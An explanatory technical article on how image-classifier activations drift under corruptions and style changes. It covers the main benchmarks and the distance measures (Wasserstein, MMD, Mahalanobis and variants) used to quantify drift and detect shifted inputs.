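# Activation drift in image classifiers under corruption and style change

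## What does it mean for activations to leave the clean-data region?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixels and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "golden retriever" or "parachute". It computes these probabilities through many layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. That list, treated as a vector, is the layer's activation for the picture.

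Engineers train most image classifiers on ordinary photographs, the clean data. The activations of these photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible activations, called the clean-data region. Adding fog to a photograph or redrawing it as a sketch moves its activations away from those of the clean original, a change called activation drift. Accuracy tends to fall as activations drift, yet the classifier may still output a high probability for a wrong class. Whether "leaving the region" explains such errors depends a good deal on what the phrase means, and researchers use it in several ways.

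### From pixels to confidence

A colour photograph of a golden retriever, 224 pixels on each side, consists of 150,528 numbers. ResNet-50, a convolutional network of 50 layers, first slides 64 small filters across it, each 7 by 7 pixels. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. Over four further stages of filters, the maps shrink from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7 while the number of filters grows (*Assessing the Impact of Image Super Resolution on White Blood Cell Classification*, 2025). The last stage yields 2,048 maps, and the network averages each one down to a single number. A linear layer then turns the 2,048 numbers into 1,000, one per class, and a softmax turns those into probabilities (*Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images*, 2025).

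The 2,048 numbers are the penultimate features, written h. The linear layer computes the logits, or raw class scores, as z = Wh + b, where W is a table of 1,000 by 2,048 learned weights and b a list of learned offsets. The softmax then gives class k the probability

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the largest of these probabilities is the confidence. If the retriever's logit is 12, the next class has 9 and all others lie far below, the confidence is about 95%. Because W turns 2,048 numbers into 1,000, at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits, and together these directions form the layer's null space.

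The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) computes its logits differently. It cuts the photograph into square patches (196 of them, at 16 by 16 pixels each) and maps each patch to a vector, which has 768 numbers in the "Base" size. It then adds a code for the patch's position and puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front. These 197 vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between the vectors, and a small two-layer network then processes each vector separately. The final state of the class token serves as the penultimate features, which a linear layer turns into logits as before.

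The transformer has 197 vectors at every layer, so researchers have to choose which of them count as "the activation". In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) average the patch vectors after each layer and leave out the class token, even though the classifier's final layer reads that token. Two drift figures for the same layer of the same transformer may therefore describe different vectors.

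### What the normalisation layers store

Deep networks train faster when the activations keep a steady scale, so most designs include layers that rescale them. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, do this one channel at a time. During training their layer takes a small batch of images, computes the mean and variance of each channel over all images and positions in the batch, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A learned scale γ and shift β follow. At test time the output for one image should not depend on which other images happen to arrive with it, so the layer switches to a mean μ and variance σ² that it estimated from the training data:

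y = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. These stored means and variances are the batch-normalisation statistics. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, neither uses nor updates them, as *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) points out. They are a record of what the training images looked like from inside the network.

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 (invented figures). Its normalised activations are centred on zero for clean photographs. If fog reduces the contrast and the channel's average drops to 1.2, the normalised activations are centred on −1.6, and every later layer receives inputs unlike those it learned from. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) describe this in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* as the failure of an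 assumption on which all later layers depend.

Vision transformers instead use layer normalisation, a method from *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016). It computes the mean and variance across the units of a layer for a single input, in the same way at training and test time, so it stores no statistics from the training images that could be wrong for foggy ones. The weights are still learned from clean photographs, though, and Sabour and colleagues observed that clean and corrupted images become easier to tell apart inside transformers as the corruption gets stronger. Some convolutional networks also store no statistics. Schneider and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which also works on one image at a time, and it scored 72.4 on the standard corruption measure (explained below; lower is better), against 76.7 for the batch-normalised version. The network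 without stored statistics did only slightly better, so stale statistics can hardly be the whole problem.

### Corruption, style shift and new-class inputs

A corruption degrades an image without changing its class, such as fog added to a photograph of a golden retriever. A style shift changes how the object is rendered, as in a pencil sketch of a golden retriever. A new-class input shows something that belongs to none of the classifier's classes. For a standard ImageNet classifier, a photograph of a giraffe is a new-class input even if the photograph is sharp, because none of the 1,000 classes is a giraffe.

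The first two cases fit what statisticians call covariate shift. In the definition Schneider and colleagues use, the distribution of images p(x) changes while the distribution of labels given an image, p(y|x), stays the same. The classifier could still, in principle, output the right answer. For the giraffe, every available class is wrong, so the sensible aim is to flag the picture. The term "out-of-distribution" is commonly used for both situations. *PixMix* (2021) uses it for test sets that are separate from its corruption benchmarks, whereas *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) applies it to known objects in unfamiliar styles.

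Adversarial inputs, unlike common corruptions, contain a small change that an attacker has tailored to one particular classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) measures corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small change anyone can find.

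### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on drift comes from five test sets. Three contain existing test images with artificial corruptions added, and two contain drawings, paintings and other renditions from the web.

| Benchmark | Contents | Classes | Images | Clean version of each image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 15 corruptions at 5 severities, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 750,000 | Yes |
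| CIFAR-100-C | 15 corruptions at 5 severities, 32 × 32 pixels | 100 | 750,000 | Yes |
| ImageNet-C | 15 corruptions at 5 severities | 1,000 | 3.75 million | Yes |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, toys, embroidery and other renditions | 200 | 30,000 | No |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 1,000 | 50,000 | No |

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Their corruptions fall into four groups:

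- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The corrupted images are stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, so the "Gaussian noise" images also have a little compression damage. The CIFAR versions each apply the same scheme to 10,000 much smaller test images.

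Severity runs from 1 to 5, but the same level can do more damage under one corruption than another. Fog, for example, often hides the object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's total error on each corruption by that of an older network, AlexNet, and average the 15 ratios into a "mean corruption error". ResNet-50's score of 76.7 means that its error is, on average, 76.7% of AlexNet's. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of the clean images and, as measured by Schneider and colleagues, 60.8% of the images in ImageNet-C. Some studies, including *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), test only at severity 5, so their figures describe heavy damage rather than typical conditions.

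Hendrycks and colleagues used 1,000 naturally blurry photographs to check whether synthetic blur is a good substitute for real blur, and found that results on the synthetic blurs track results on the real ones. That work has no comparable check for the other corruption types.

For ImageNet-R, the same group searched mainly Flickr with queries such as "origami", "graffiti" and "tattoo", then had paid annotators and graduate students filter the results. The original ImageNet instructions asked for photographs only, so these styles are nearly absent from the training data. ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of the renditions, compared with 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They searched Google for "sketch of" each class name and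 kept 50 pictures per class. Where too few remained after cleaning, they added flipped and rotated copies. ImageNet-R reuses some of these line drawings, so results on the two benchmarks are not fully independent.

The last column of the table limits what researchers can measure. When fog is added to a photograph of a retriever, they can run the clean original through the same network and subtract one activation from the other. A sketch from the web has no clean original, so they can only compare sketches of retrievers with photographs of other retrievers. The difference then mixes the effect of style with the effects of pose, background and other content.

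### Three meanings of "manifold"

Many papers call the clean-data region a manifold and describe shifted images as "off-manifold". In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved, with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Some of these papers use the word in that sense. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) trained small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in the last hidden layer. He then compressed those 128 activations to a few numbers, reconstructed them, and passed the reconstruction to the original output layer. Eight numbers, in some cases four, were enough to keep the classification accuracy. So the features needed for classification seem to vary in only a few dimensions, at least in networks of this size.

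Other authors mean a region of high density, where clean activations are common. An activation can easily leave one kind of region without leaving the other. If the surface is a curled sheet of paper with most of the data near its middle, a point just above the middle is off the surface but close to plenty of data, while a point in an empty corner is on the surface but in a region of low density.

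"Region" can also mean a set of class clusters, with one cluster of penultimate-layer features for retrievers, another for parachutes, and so on. If a blurred retriever's features land in the middle of the Labrador cluster, they have left their own cluster but are still on the surface and in the dense region, because clean Labradors' features are there too.

To claim that noise pushes activations in directions that clean images never use, we need the surface and some estimate of which directions it occupies. To call an activation improbable under clean data, we need only the density. To claim that blur moves images toward the wrong class, we need the clusters, and class labels to find them. A common explanation of errors, that the classifier fails *because* the image went off-manifold, often mixes these meanings. The distinction matters because an image can be misclassified without leaving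 the clean data as a whole, as happens with the retriever among the Labradors.

### Why "outside" needs a comparison

A more literal definition counts a point as inside the data if it lies within the data's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point. In the plane, this is the shape a rubber band makes around a set of pins. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation if the new point falls within the hull of the training set and extrapolation otherwise. They conclude that in more than about 100 dimensions interpolation almost never happens, even for ordinary test images.

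Part of the argument is a known theorem about N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. The chance that a new point falls inside their convex hull goes to zero as d grows, unless N exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. At d = 100 that is about 11 trillion points, while ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also gives the intuition, which is that high-dimensional shapes have nearly all their volume close to the boundary. In a ball of 2,048 dimensions, a smaller ball with the same center and 99% of the radius holds about a billionth of the volume. Almost every new point therefore falls near the surface, where the training points are too sparse to enclose it.

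Because real activations are not evenly spread in a ball, Balestriero and colleagues also ran the test on the 512 features of a trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the training hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. For CIFAR, the shares were 92%, 21% and 0%. Even for artificial data along a single curve that bends through many dimensions, the required number of training points grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve.

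Bonnasse-Gahot accepts the geometry but disputes what it implies about neural networks. He argues that if the activations lie on a curved surface, one should flatten the surface before looking for the hull. In the few coordinates of his bottleneck, most test images do fall inside the hull. But keeping the classification accuracy only shows that the bottleneck preserves class information, not that it preserves which points enclose which. Balestriero and colleagues had already demonstrated this kind of failure with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. None of the corners lies in the hull of the others, but standard methods for plotting data in two dimensions placed many of them in the interior.

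Both sides of the dispute agree that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy, and for the study of drift this matters more than the dispute itself. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples predicts correct classification better. If nearly all clean test photographs lie outside the hull in the full feature space, then we cannot attribute a foggy photograph's position outside it to the fog.

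Activations from corrupted or restyled images should be compared with those from clean images that the network did not train on. Suppose the features of a foggy retriever image lie 12 units from the nearest training example. The fog has caused a visible departure if held-out clean retrievers typically lie 6 to 8 units away, but not if they typically lie 11 to 13 units away. Using training images as the baseline would be misleading because the network was fitted to them, so even a clean new image may appear to have drifted. The mix of classes must also match. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so comparing its features with those of the full validation set would count the missing 800 classes as part of the drift.

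## How is the drift measured?

Corruption benchmarks include a clean original of every image, so researchers can measure how far each image's activation moves when the image is corrupted. Sketches and other renditions have no matching original, so researchers either compare the activations of a set of renditions with those of a set of photographs, or measure how unusual each rendition's activation is among clean activations. These methods can give very different results for the same images, so readers need to know which one produced a drift figure to interpret it.

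### Clean and corrupted copies of the same image

Sabour and colleagues measure drift with paired displacement. Write h_l(x_i) for the activation of clean image i at layer l, and h_l(x̃_i) for the activation of its corrupted copy. The relative drift at that layer is

δ_l = Σ_i ‖h_l(x̃_i) − h_l(x_i)‖ / Σ_i ‖h_l(x_i)‖,

the average distance moved divided by the average length of a clean activation. If clean activations are 20 units long on average and fog moves them by 5 units on average, the relative drift is 0.25. The division compensates for differences in scale between layers. In a transformer with 12 blocks, Sabour and colleagues compute δ_l at 13 points (the input embedding and the output of each block) and average the 13 values, which gives one figure for each corruption at each severity.

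A small δ_l does not show that the images stayed in the clean-data region, because δ_l divides the drift by the length of the activation, which can be much larger than the distance between clean activations. Suppose every clean image in a layer lands near the point (100, 0), and two clean images are typically 1 unit apart. A corruption that moves each image by 5 units has a relative drift of only 5%, even though 5 units is five times the typical distance between clean images.

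An average of distances also contains no information about direction, so δ_l can be the same whether the activations all move the same way or scatter. To show the shared movement, Sabour and colleagues also average the activations over all images and plot the path of this average through the layers. The distance between two averages can never exceed the average distance, and it can be much smaller. If noise pushes half of the activations in one direction and half in the opposite direction by the same amount, their average doesn't change.

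The same group summarises the shape of a single image's path through the network with two further numbers. One compares the average step between successive layers with the straight-line distance from start to finish:

Mag = (1/L) Σ_l ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖ / ‖h_L − h_0‖,

where L is the number of blocks. For a walk of 3 units east and then 4 units north, the average step is 3.5 and the endpoints are 5 apart, so Mag is 0.7. A straight walk in two steps has a Mag of 0.5. In general the lowest possible value is 1/L, about 0.083 for 12 blocks, and detours raise it. The other number does the same for turns, with angles between activations in place of distances:

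Ang = (1/L) Σ_l ∠(h_{l+1}, h_l) / ∠(h_L, h_0).

Neither number requires a clean copy of the image, so in principle both would work for sketches too, although Sabour and colleagues apply them only to corruptions. But neither measures where the path lies. A corruption that added the same vector to the activation at every layer would not change Mag, and one that doubled every activation would change neither number. So different values show that two paths differ, but paths with equal values may differ too.

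### Distances between whole sets

The Wasserstein distance does not require anyone to know which corrupted activation belongs to which clean one. For two sets of equal size, match each clean activation with one corrupted activation, in whatever way brings the matched pairs closest together. The root-mean-square distance between the partners is the Wasserstein distance (strictly, the version of order 2). Schneider and colleagues avoid the search for the best matching by assuming that each set follows a normal distribution. Its mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ then determine the answer:

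W² = ‖μ_s − μ_t‖² + tr(Σ_s + Σ_t − 2(Σ_t^{1/2} Σ_s Σ_t^{1/2})^{1/2}).

The subscript s stands for the clean "source" data, t for the corrupted "target" data, and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Schneider and colleagues work with the batch-normalisation statistics, which include no covariances between channels, so their distance reduces to a sum over channels of

(μ_s − μ_t)² + (σ_s − σ_t)².

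If a corruption moves a channel's mean from 0 to 0.6 and its standard deviation from 1 to 1.8, the squared Wasserstein distance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the distance is 1.0.

This distance grows with the scale of the channel. If all the activations in the example were twice as large, it would be 2.0, and an average over layers would mostly reflect the layers with the largest numbers, such as the first. Schneider and colleagues therefore also divide by the clean standard deviation, which makes the distance 1.0 again. Their third measure, the Jeffrey divergence, depends on the ratio of the two variances instead of the difference in standard deviations, so it can be much larger than the Wasserstein distance when a channel's activations become nearly constant. If the standard deviation changes from 1 to 1.9 or from 1 to 0.1 while the mean stays fixed, the Wasserstein distance is 0.9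 in both cases, but the Jeffrey divergence is 0.47 for the increase and 24.5 for the decrease.

Schneider and colleagues collected statistics for 95 conditions (the 15 standard corruptions and four spare ones, at five severities each). They went through the network stage by stage, updating the batch-normalisation statistics of each stage before moving on. The statistics of a late layer therefore come from a network whose earlier layers they had already corrected for the corruption. These statistics describe the shift that remains after that correction, which may differ from the drift in the unmodified classifier.

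The Fréchet distance between two normal distributions is the same quantity under another name. People who evaluate image generators usually report its square, computed with full covariances on the features of one fixed network so that scores are comparable. Studying drift in a particular classifier requires that classifier's own features, since another network may respond quite differently to the same blur.

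All set distances miss changes that only swap activations between images. Suppose a data set has two images with one-number activations, −1 for a retriever and +1 for a Labrador, and a corruption swaps these values. Each image has moved by 2, so the mean paired displacement is 2. The set still contains −1 and +1, so its distance from the clean set is 0. A classifier that separates the breeds at zero would now get both images wrong.

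The Wasserstein distance is never larger than the root-mean-square paired displacement, because it uses the best possible matching, and pairing every image with its own corrupted copy is only one of the options. The normal approximation can only lower the distance. A large set distance therefore guarantees that individual images have moved far, but they may also have moved far when the set distance is small.

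The normal approximation has a gap of its own, because two sets can share a mean and covariance and still look nothing alike. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can pick up such differences. It uses a kernel, a function that is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones, such as k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2s²). With x and x′ drawn from the clean set and y and y′ from the corrupted one,

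MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average. If clean images resemble each other more than they resemble corrupted ones, the result is above zero. For a numerical case, let half of a feature's clean values be −1 and half +1. After corruption, three quarters are 0, one eighth are −2 and one eighth are +2. The mean is still 0 and the standard deviation still 1, so the Wasserstein formula gives 0. With s = 1, MMD² is about 0.15.

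The result depends strongly on the width s. At s = 10, the same data give an MMD² of about 0.00000002, because the kernel is then close to 1 for every pair of points. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) also notes that kernel methods of this kind scale poorly with the dimension of the data, which is a problem for features with 2,048 entries. MMD is also 0 for the two dogs that swapped places, because it compares sets.

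### MAGDiff and activation graphs

Arnal and colleagues avoid the problem of dimension by reducing each image to one distance per class before comparing sets of images. Their method applies to a dense layer, in which every input unit feeds every output unit. The layer multiplies the activation x(i) of input unit i by a weight W(j, i) on the way to output unit j. The activation graph of an image is the table of these products. For each class, they average the graphs of the training images in that class. The MAGDiff value of a new image for class c is the square root of the summed squared differences between its graph and the average graph for c. With ten classes, each image becomes a list of ten numbers.

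The weights are the same for every image, so the definition simplifies to

MAGDiff_c(x)² = Σ_i a_i² (x(i) − m_c(i))²,

where m_c is the mean activation of class c and a_i² is the sum of the squared weights that leave unit i. MAGDiff is thus a Euclidean distance to the class mean in which units with strong outgoing weights count for more. It does not allow for cancellation between units. If two units each feed one output unit with weight 1, and a corruption raises one of them by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the output does not change. For an image that started at the class mean, MAGDiff nevertheless goes from 0 to √2. It therefore includes movement in the layer's null space, which makes it a measure of how far activations have moved and not of how much the movement matters to the next layer.

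To decide whether a batch of new images has shifted, Arnal and colleagues run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the ten numbers separately. The test statistic is

T = max_z |F_0(z) − F_1(z)|,

where F_0(z) is the share of clean images with a value of at most z, and F_1(z) is the same share for the new images. If 30% of clean images lie within 5 units of the retriever average but only 10% of foggy images do, T is at least 0.2. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so Arnal and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction and divide the significance level by the number of tests. A level of 0.05 becomes 0.005 for ten classes and would become 0.00005 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They concede that this can be overly cautious.

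Arnal and colleagues compared MAGDiff with the same tests applied to the classifier's output probabilities, using data sets that included CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. MAGDiff detected shifts more often, in many cases by a wide margin. They had expected this, because each layer may discard information and a covariate shift can leave the output probabilities nearly unchanged.

This kind of test checks whether a shift exists, not how large it is. With 100 clean and 100 corrupted images, a single test at the 0.005 level requires a T of about 0.24. With 10,000 of each, it requires only about 0.024. A p-value of 0.0001 may therefore reflect a serious shift in a small sample or a trivial one in a large sample.

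### Distances for a single image

A warning system for a camera may have to judge one picture at a time, without a clean copy. The obvious choice is the Euclidean distance from the mean of the clean activations, but clean activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

When the features are uncorrelated, Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance computed after dividing the deviation along each axis by the clean standard deviation along that axis. Suppose clean activations centre on the origin, with a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the centre but only one standard deviation out, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1. The point (0, 1.5) is only 1.5 units from the centre but three standard deviations out, so its Mahalanobis distance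 is 3.

Classifiers need a slightly different version, because their features form a cluster for each class. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes the usual one, which dates back to Lee and colleagues in 2018. It computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then takes the distance to the nearest class mean. Müller and Hein leave out the square root, so the two points above would have distances of 1 and 9, and published figures can differ for this reason alone.

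Measuring distance to the nearest class can miss drift that leads to errors. If the features of a blurred retriever image land among those of Labradors, the distance is small and the image looks ordinary. With labelled test images, a researcher can detect the drift by measuring the distance to the retriever mean instead.

In high dimensions, the Mahalanobis distance is better at detecting small shifts in every direction than a large shift in one, even if that one direction decides between two breeds. For normally distributed features with 2,048 entries, the squared distance of a clean image from its own class mean averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. A corruption that shifts the image by three standard deviations in a single direction adds only about 9, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in all 2,048 directions adds about 184,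 which is clearly noticeable.

Nearest-neighbour distance does not assume a normal distribution, so the clusters can have any shape. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside a Mahalanobis distance. It divides each vector of penultimate-layer features by its length, finds the closest training images in feature space, and flags the new image if they are too far away. However, all directions count equally again, and the result depends on the number of neighbours and stored training images. Storing more images can only bring the nearest one closer, even though the test image is the same.

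It is also possible to measure only the part of an activation that lies outside the main clean subspace. Principal component analysis finds the k directions in which clean activations vary most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, the leftover part has length

r(h) = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)‖.

In the two-axis example with k = 1, the main subspace is the first axis. The point (0, 1.5) has a residual of 1.5, while (3, 0) and (30, 0) both have a residual of 0, even though (30, 0) is ten standard deviations from the centre. The residual measures departure from the surface on which clean data lie, which is the sense of "manifold" closest to the mathematical one. An image can move any distance along that surface without raising the residual. The clean images determine the main subspace, whereas the next layer's weights determine the classifier's null space, so a displacement out of the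 main subspace can still change the logits.

### Correcting Mahalanobis distance for feature norm

The Mahalanobis distance works well for some classifiers and badly for others that are just as accurate. Müller and Hein traced much of the difference to the feature norm, the length of the feature vector. If features followed a normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions, their norms would hardly vary. For example, with a mean at the origin and a variance of 1 in every direction, nearly all norms would fall between 30 and 34. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 penultimate features, the norms vary far more than they would under a normal distribution, both between classes and within them.

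This makes the score unreliable, because images with long feature vectors get large distances and images with short ones get small distances, whether or not they belong to a known class. Plain black images, for example, contain little variation, so they often produce weak activations and short feature vectors, and the detector accepts them as normal. With SwinV2, the standard Mahalanobis distance failed on 10 of 17 sets of simple artificial images, accepting at least 10% of the images in each. This suggests that a corruption that shortens the feature vector could lower the Mahalanobis distance even while moving the image's features away from those of the clean original.

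Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its norm before estimating the class means and the covariance, and does the same to the feature vector of each test image. With SwinV2, the number of failures on the artificial images fell from 10 to 0. The method assumes that all classes have the same spread, and normalisation brought them closer to this. Müller and Hein's measure of how far the variances of individual classes depart from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B.

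They then tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five collections of new-class inputs. They set each method's threshold so that the method accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, then measured the percentage of new-class inputs it also accepts, where lower is better. The table gives some of these results next to those for nearest-neighbour distance and for ViM, which combines the residual outside the main subspace with the logits.

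| Classifier | Nearest neighbour | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 40.0 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 40.2 | 41.1 | 39.8 | 32.5 |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | 54.3 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.8 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 47.0 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| Average of 44 classifiers | 48.9 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

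The three transformers in the table were pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 classifiers. Two of the three exceptions are transformers trained with "augreg", a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation, and their feature norms were already well behaved. The third is an ordinary ResNet-50, the architecture used in much of the corruption literature, so the correction is not a safe default for that work. Training also makes a large difference. The standard Mahalanobis distance accepts 49.5% of new-class inputs for one ResNet-50 in the table and 95.5% for the other.

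Rajasekaran and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance beat the Mahalanobis distance throughout their experiments on standard benchmarks, whereas nearest-neighbour distance does worse on Müller and Hein's average. The two groups used different trained networks and different versions of the Mahalanobis distance, so both rankings may well be right for the networks each group tested.

Mahalanobis++ discards the norm, so it assigns the vectors (4, 2) and (2, 1) the same distance, even though halving the features also halves the part of each logit that depends on them and can change the confidence a good deal. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) instead divides each vector h by ‖h‖^β. Setting β = 0 gives the standard distance, β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++, and values in between keep part of the norm's effect. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 100 and 25 shrink to 10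 and 5, so a fourfold difference in norm becomes a twofold one. This method requires choosing β, whereas Mahalanobis++ has nothing to tune, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out.

Müller and Hein's main results show which distance best detects images from classes the classifier was not trained on. A distance that does this well does not necessarily rise steadily as fog in an image gets thicker.

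### Choices that change the answer

Measured drift depends on which layers are included. Drift in the penultimate features affects the logits directly, while later layers may reduce or amplify drift in early layers. An average over all layers combines both kinds of drift, and each layer's contribution depends on the scaling. Using the same ResNet-50 and the same corruptions, Schneider and colleagues found that raw and normalised Wasserstein distances led to different conclusions about which layers shift most.

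**Pooling.** If noise adds an independent random error to each of a transformer's 196 patch vectors, the averaging that Sabour and colleagues use shrinks that error by a factor of √196, or 14. Batch-normalisation statistics also pool over positions, but they keep the variance as well as the mean, and the error increases the variance. Noise could therefore look milder when measured by the averaged vectors than by the batch-normalisation statistics. For their Mahalanobis distance, Rajasekaran and colleagues keep only the largest and smallest value that enters each activation function in the network. One reason they give is that these extremes recover some of the magnitude information that the normalised penultimate features lack.

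**Sample size.** Without corruption, paired displacement is exactly zero for any number of images, but a set distance is not, because two random samples of clean images never have quite the same mean. With 2,048 features of variance 1, the difference in means alone produces a distance of about 9 for samples of 50 images and about 0.3 for samples of 50,000. Comparing 50 sketches of retrievers with 50 photographs of retrievers would therefore give a sizeable distance even if style had no effect. Schneider and colleagues derive bounds on this error for a single channel. When the statistics are estimated from eight independent samples, the expected squared distance from the true values is at least 0.13 times the channel's variance. They also recommend shuffling the test images, since a batch that contains only a few classes has unusual statistics even without corruption. Splitting the clean images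 into two random halves and measuring the distance between them shows how much of a result is sampling error.

Schneider and colleagues treat channels as uncorrelated and expect that full covariances would improve their estimates. This simplification can hide a large change. For example, if the correlation between two channels with variance 1 flips from +0.9 to −0.9, the means and variances stay the same, so the channel-by-channel distance is 0, while the formula with full covariances gives 1.5.

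A full covariance matrix is hard to estimate because, for 2,048 features, it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. ImageNet has roughly 1,280 training images per class, fewer than the number of features, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance requires one. Sharing one matrix across all classes helps, but some directions may still have almost no variance, and dividing by a tiny variance magnifies small errors. The usual fix is to add a constant to every diagonal entry.

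That constant can reverse a result. In the example with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, the point (0, 1.5) is farther from the centre than (3, 0) when C = 0. Once C exceeds about 2.7, (3, 0) is farther, and for very large C the measure becomes proportional to Euclidean distance. Rajasekaran and colleagues standardise their features first, so that C has a comparable effect everywhere, and found that C = 1 worked well across their networks and data sets. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses feature vectors of length 1 and adds a constant of 0.00001. With 2,048 features in each vector, the average variance per feature is at most 0.0005, so even this constant is larger than the variance in the directions where the data vary least.

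Rajasekaran and colleagues fit their Mahalanobis distance only to training images that the network classifies correctly. This gives a tidier reference region than using all clean images, but a clean photograph that is hard to classify may then count as unusual. Paired displacement is zero for clean images by definition, so it has no natural scale for judging how large a displacement is. One can create a scale by measuring the displacement from a change that should not matter, such as moving the crop by a few pixels. For ImageNet-C, one could instead save the clean photographs with the same JPEG compression as the corrupted ones. This compression can affect accuracy, since Schneider and colleagues mention an earlier finding that classifiers do worse on the compressed files than on images corrupted directly in memory.

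## How do corruptions move activations from layer to layer?

Activations generally move further from their clean positions as a corruption gets stronger. Where in the network they move most is harder to establish, because the two main studies of depth examine different networks and measure different things. The evidence is clearer for the last layers, where activations for clean images of the same class lie close together and those for corrupted images are more scattered.

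### Paired drift in a vision transformer

Sabour and colleagues ran a Base-size vision transformer with 16-by-16-pixel patches (ViT-B/16) on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C without adapting it to the corruptions. They computed the relative drift δ_l at 13 depths for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in each benchmark.

They averaged δ_l over the 15 corruptions and plotted it against depth, with one curve per severity. Drift generally grows with severity, but they draw no conclusion from the curves about which blocks drift most. The shape of each image's path through the network also changes. In their examples, the ratios Mag and Ang, which summarise the path's detours and turns, are further from the clean values at higher severities.

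The curve can fall even when activations move further from their clean positions, because δ_l is relative to the length of the clean activations. Suppose a corruption moves activations by 2 units at an early block, where clean activations are 10 units long, and by 6 units at a later block, where clean activations are 60 units long. The displacement triples, but the relative drift falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

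The start of the curve depends heavily on averaging the patch vectors and leaving out the class token. At the input embedding, each patch vector is a linear function of the patch's pixels, so their average equals the embedding of the average patch, plus a constant. Independent noise nearly cancels out in the average patch. Blur hardly changes it, since blurring only spreads each pixel's light over its neighbours, but fog and added brightness do change it. A curve for noise alone would therefore start near zero, unlike one for brightness, even if the noise had large effects in later blocks. The published curves mix these cases because they combine all 15 corruptions.

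The last point on the curve describes the patch vectors that leave the twelfth block. If the classifier reads only the class token, it discards these vectors, so their drift has no effect on the prediction. Drift in earlier blocks can still matter because patch vectors there can influence the class token through attention.

### Where a ResNet-50 shifts most

Schneider and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between a ResNet-50's batch-normalisation statistics on clean and corrupted images. Averaged over corruptions, the distance was largest in the early and late downsampling layers.

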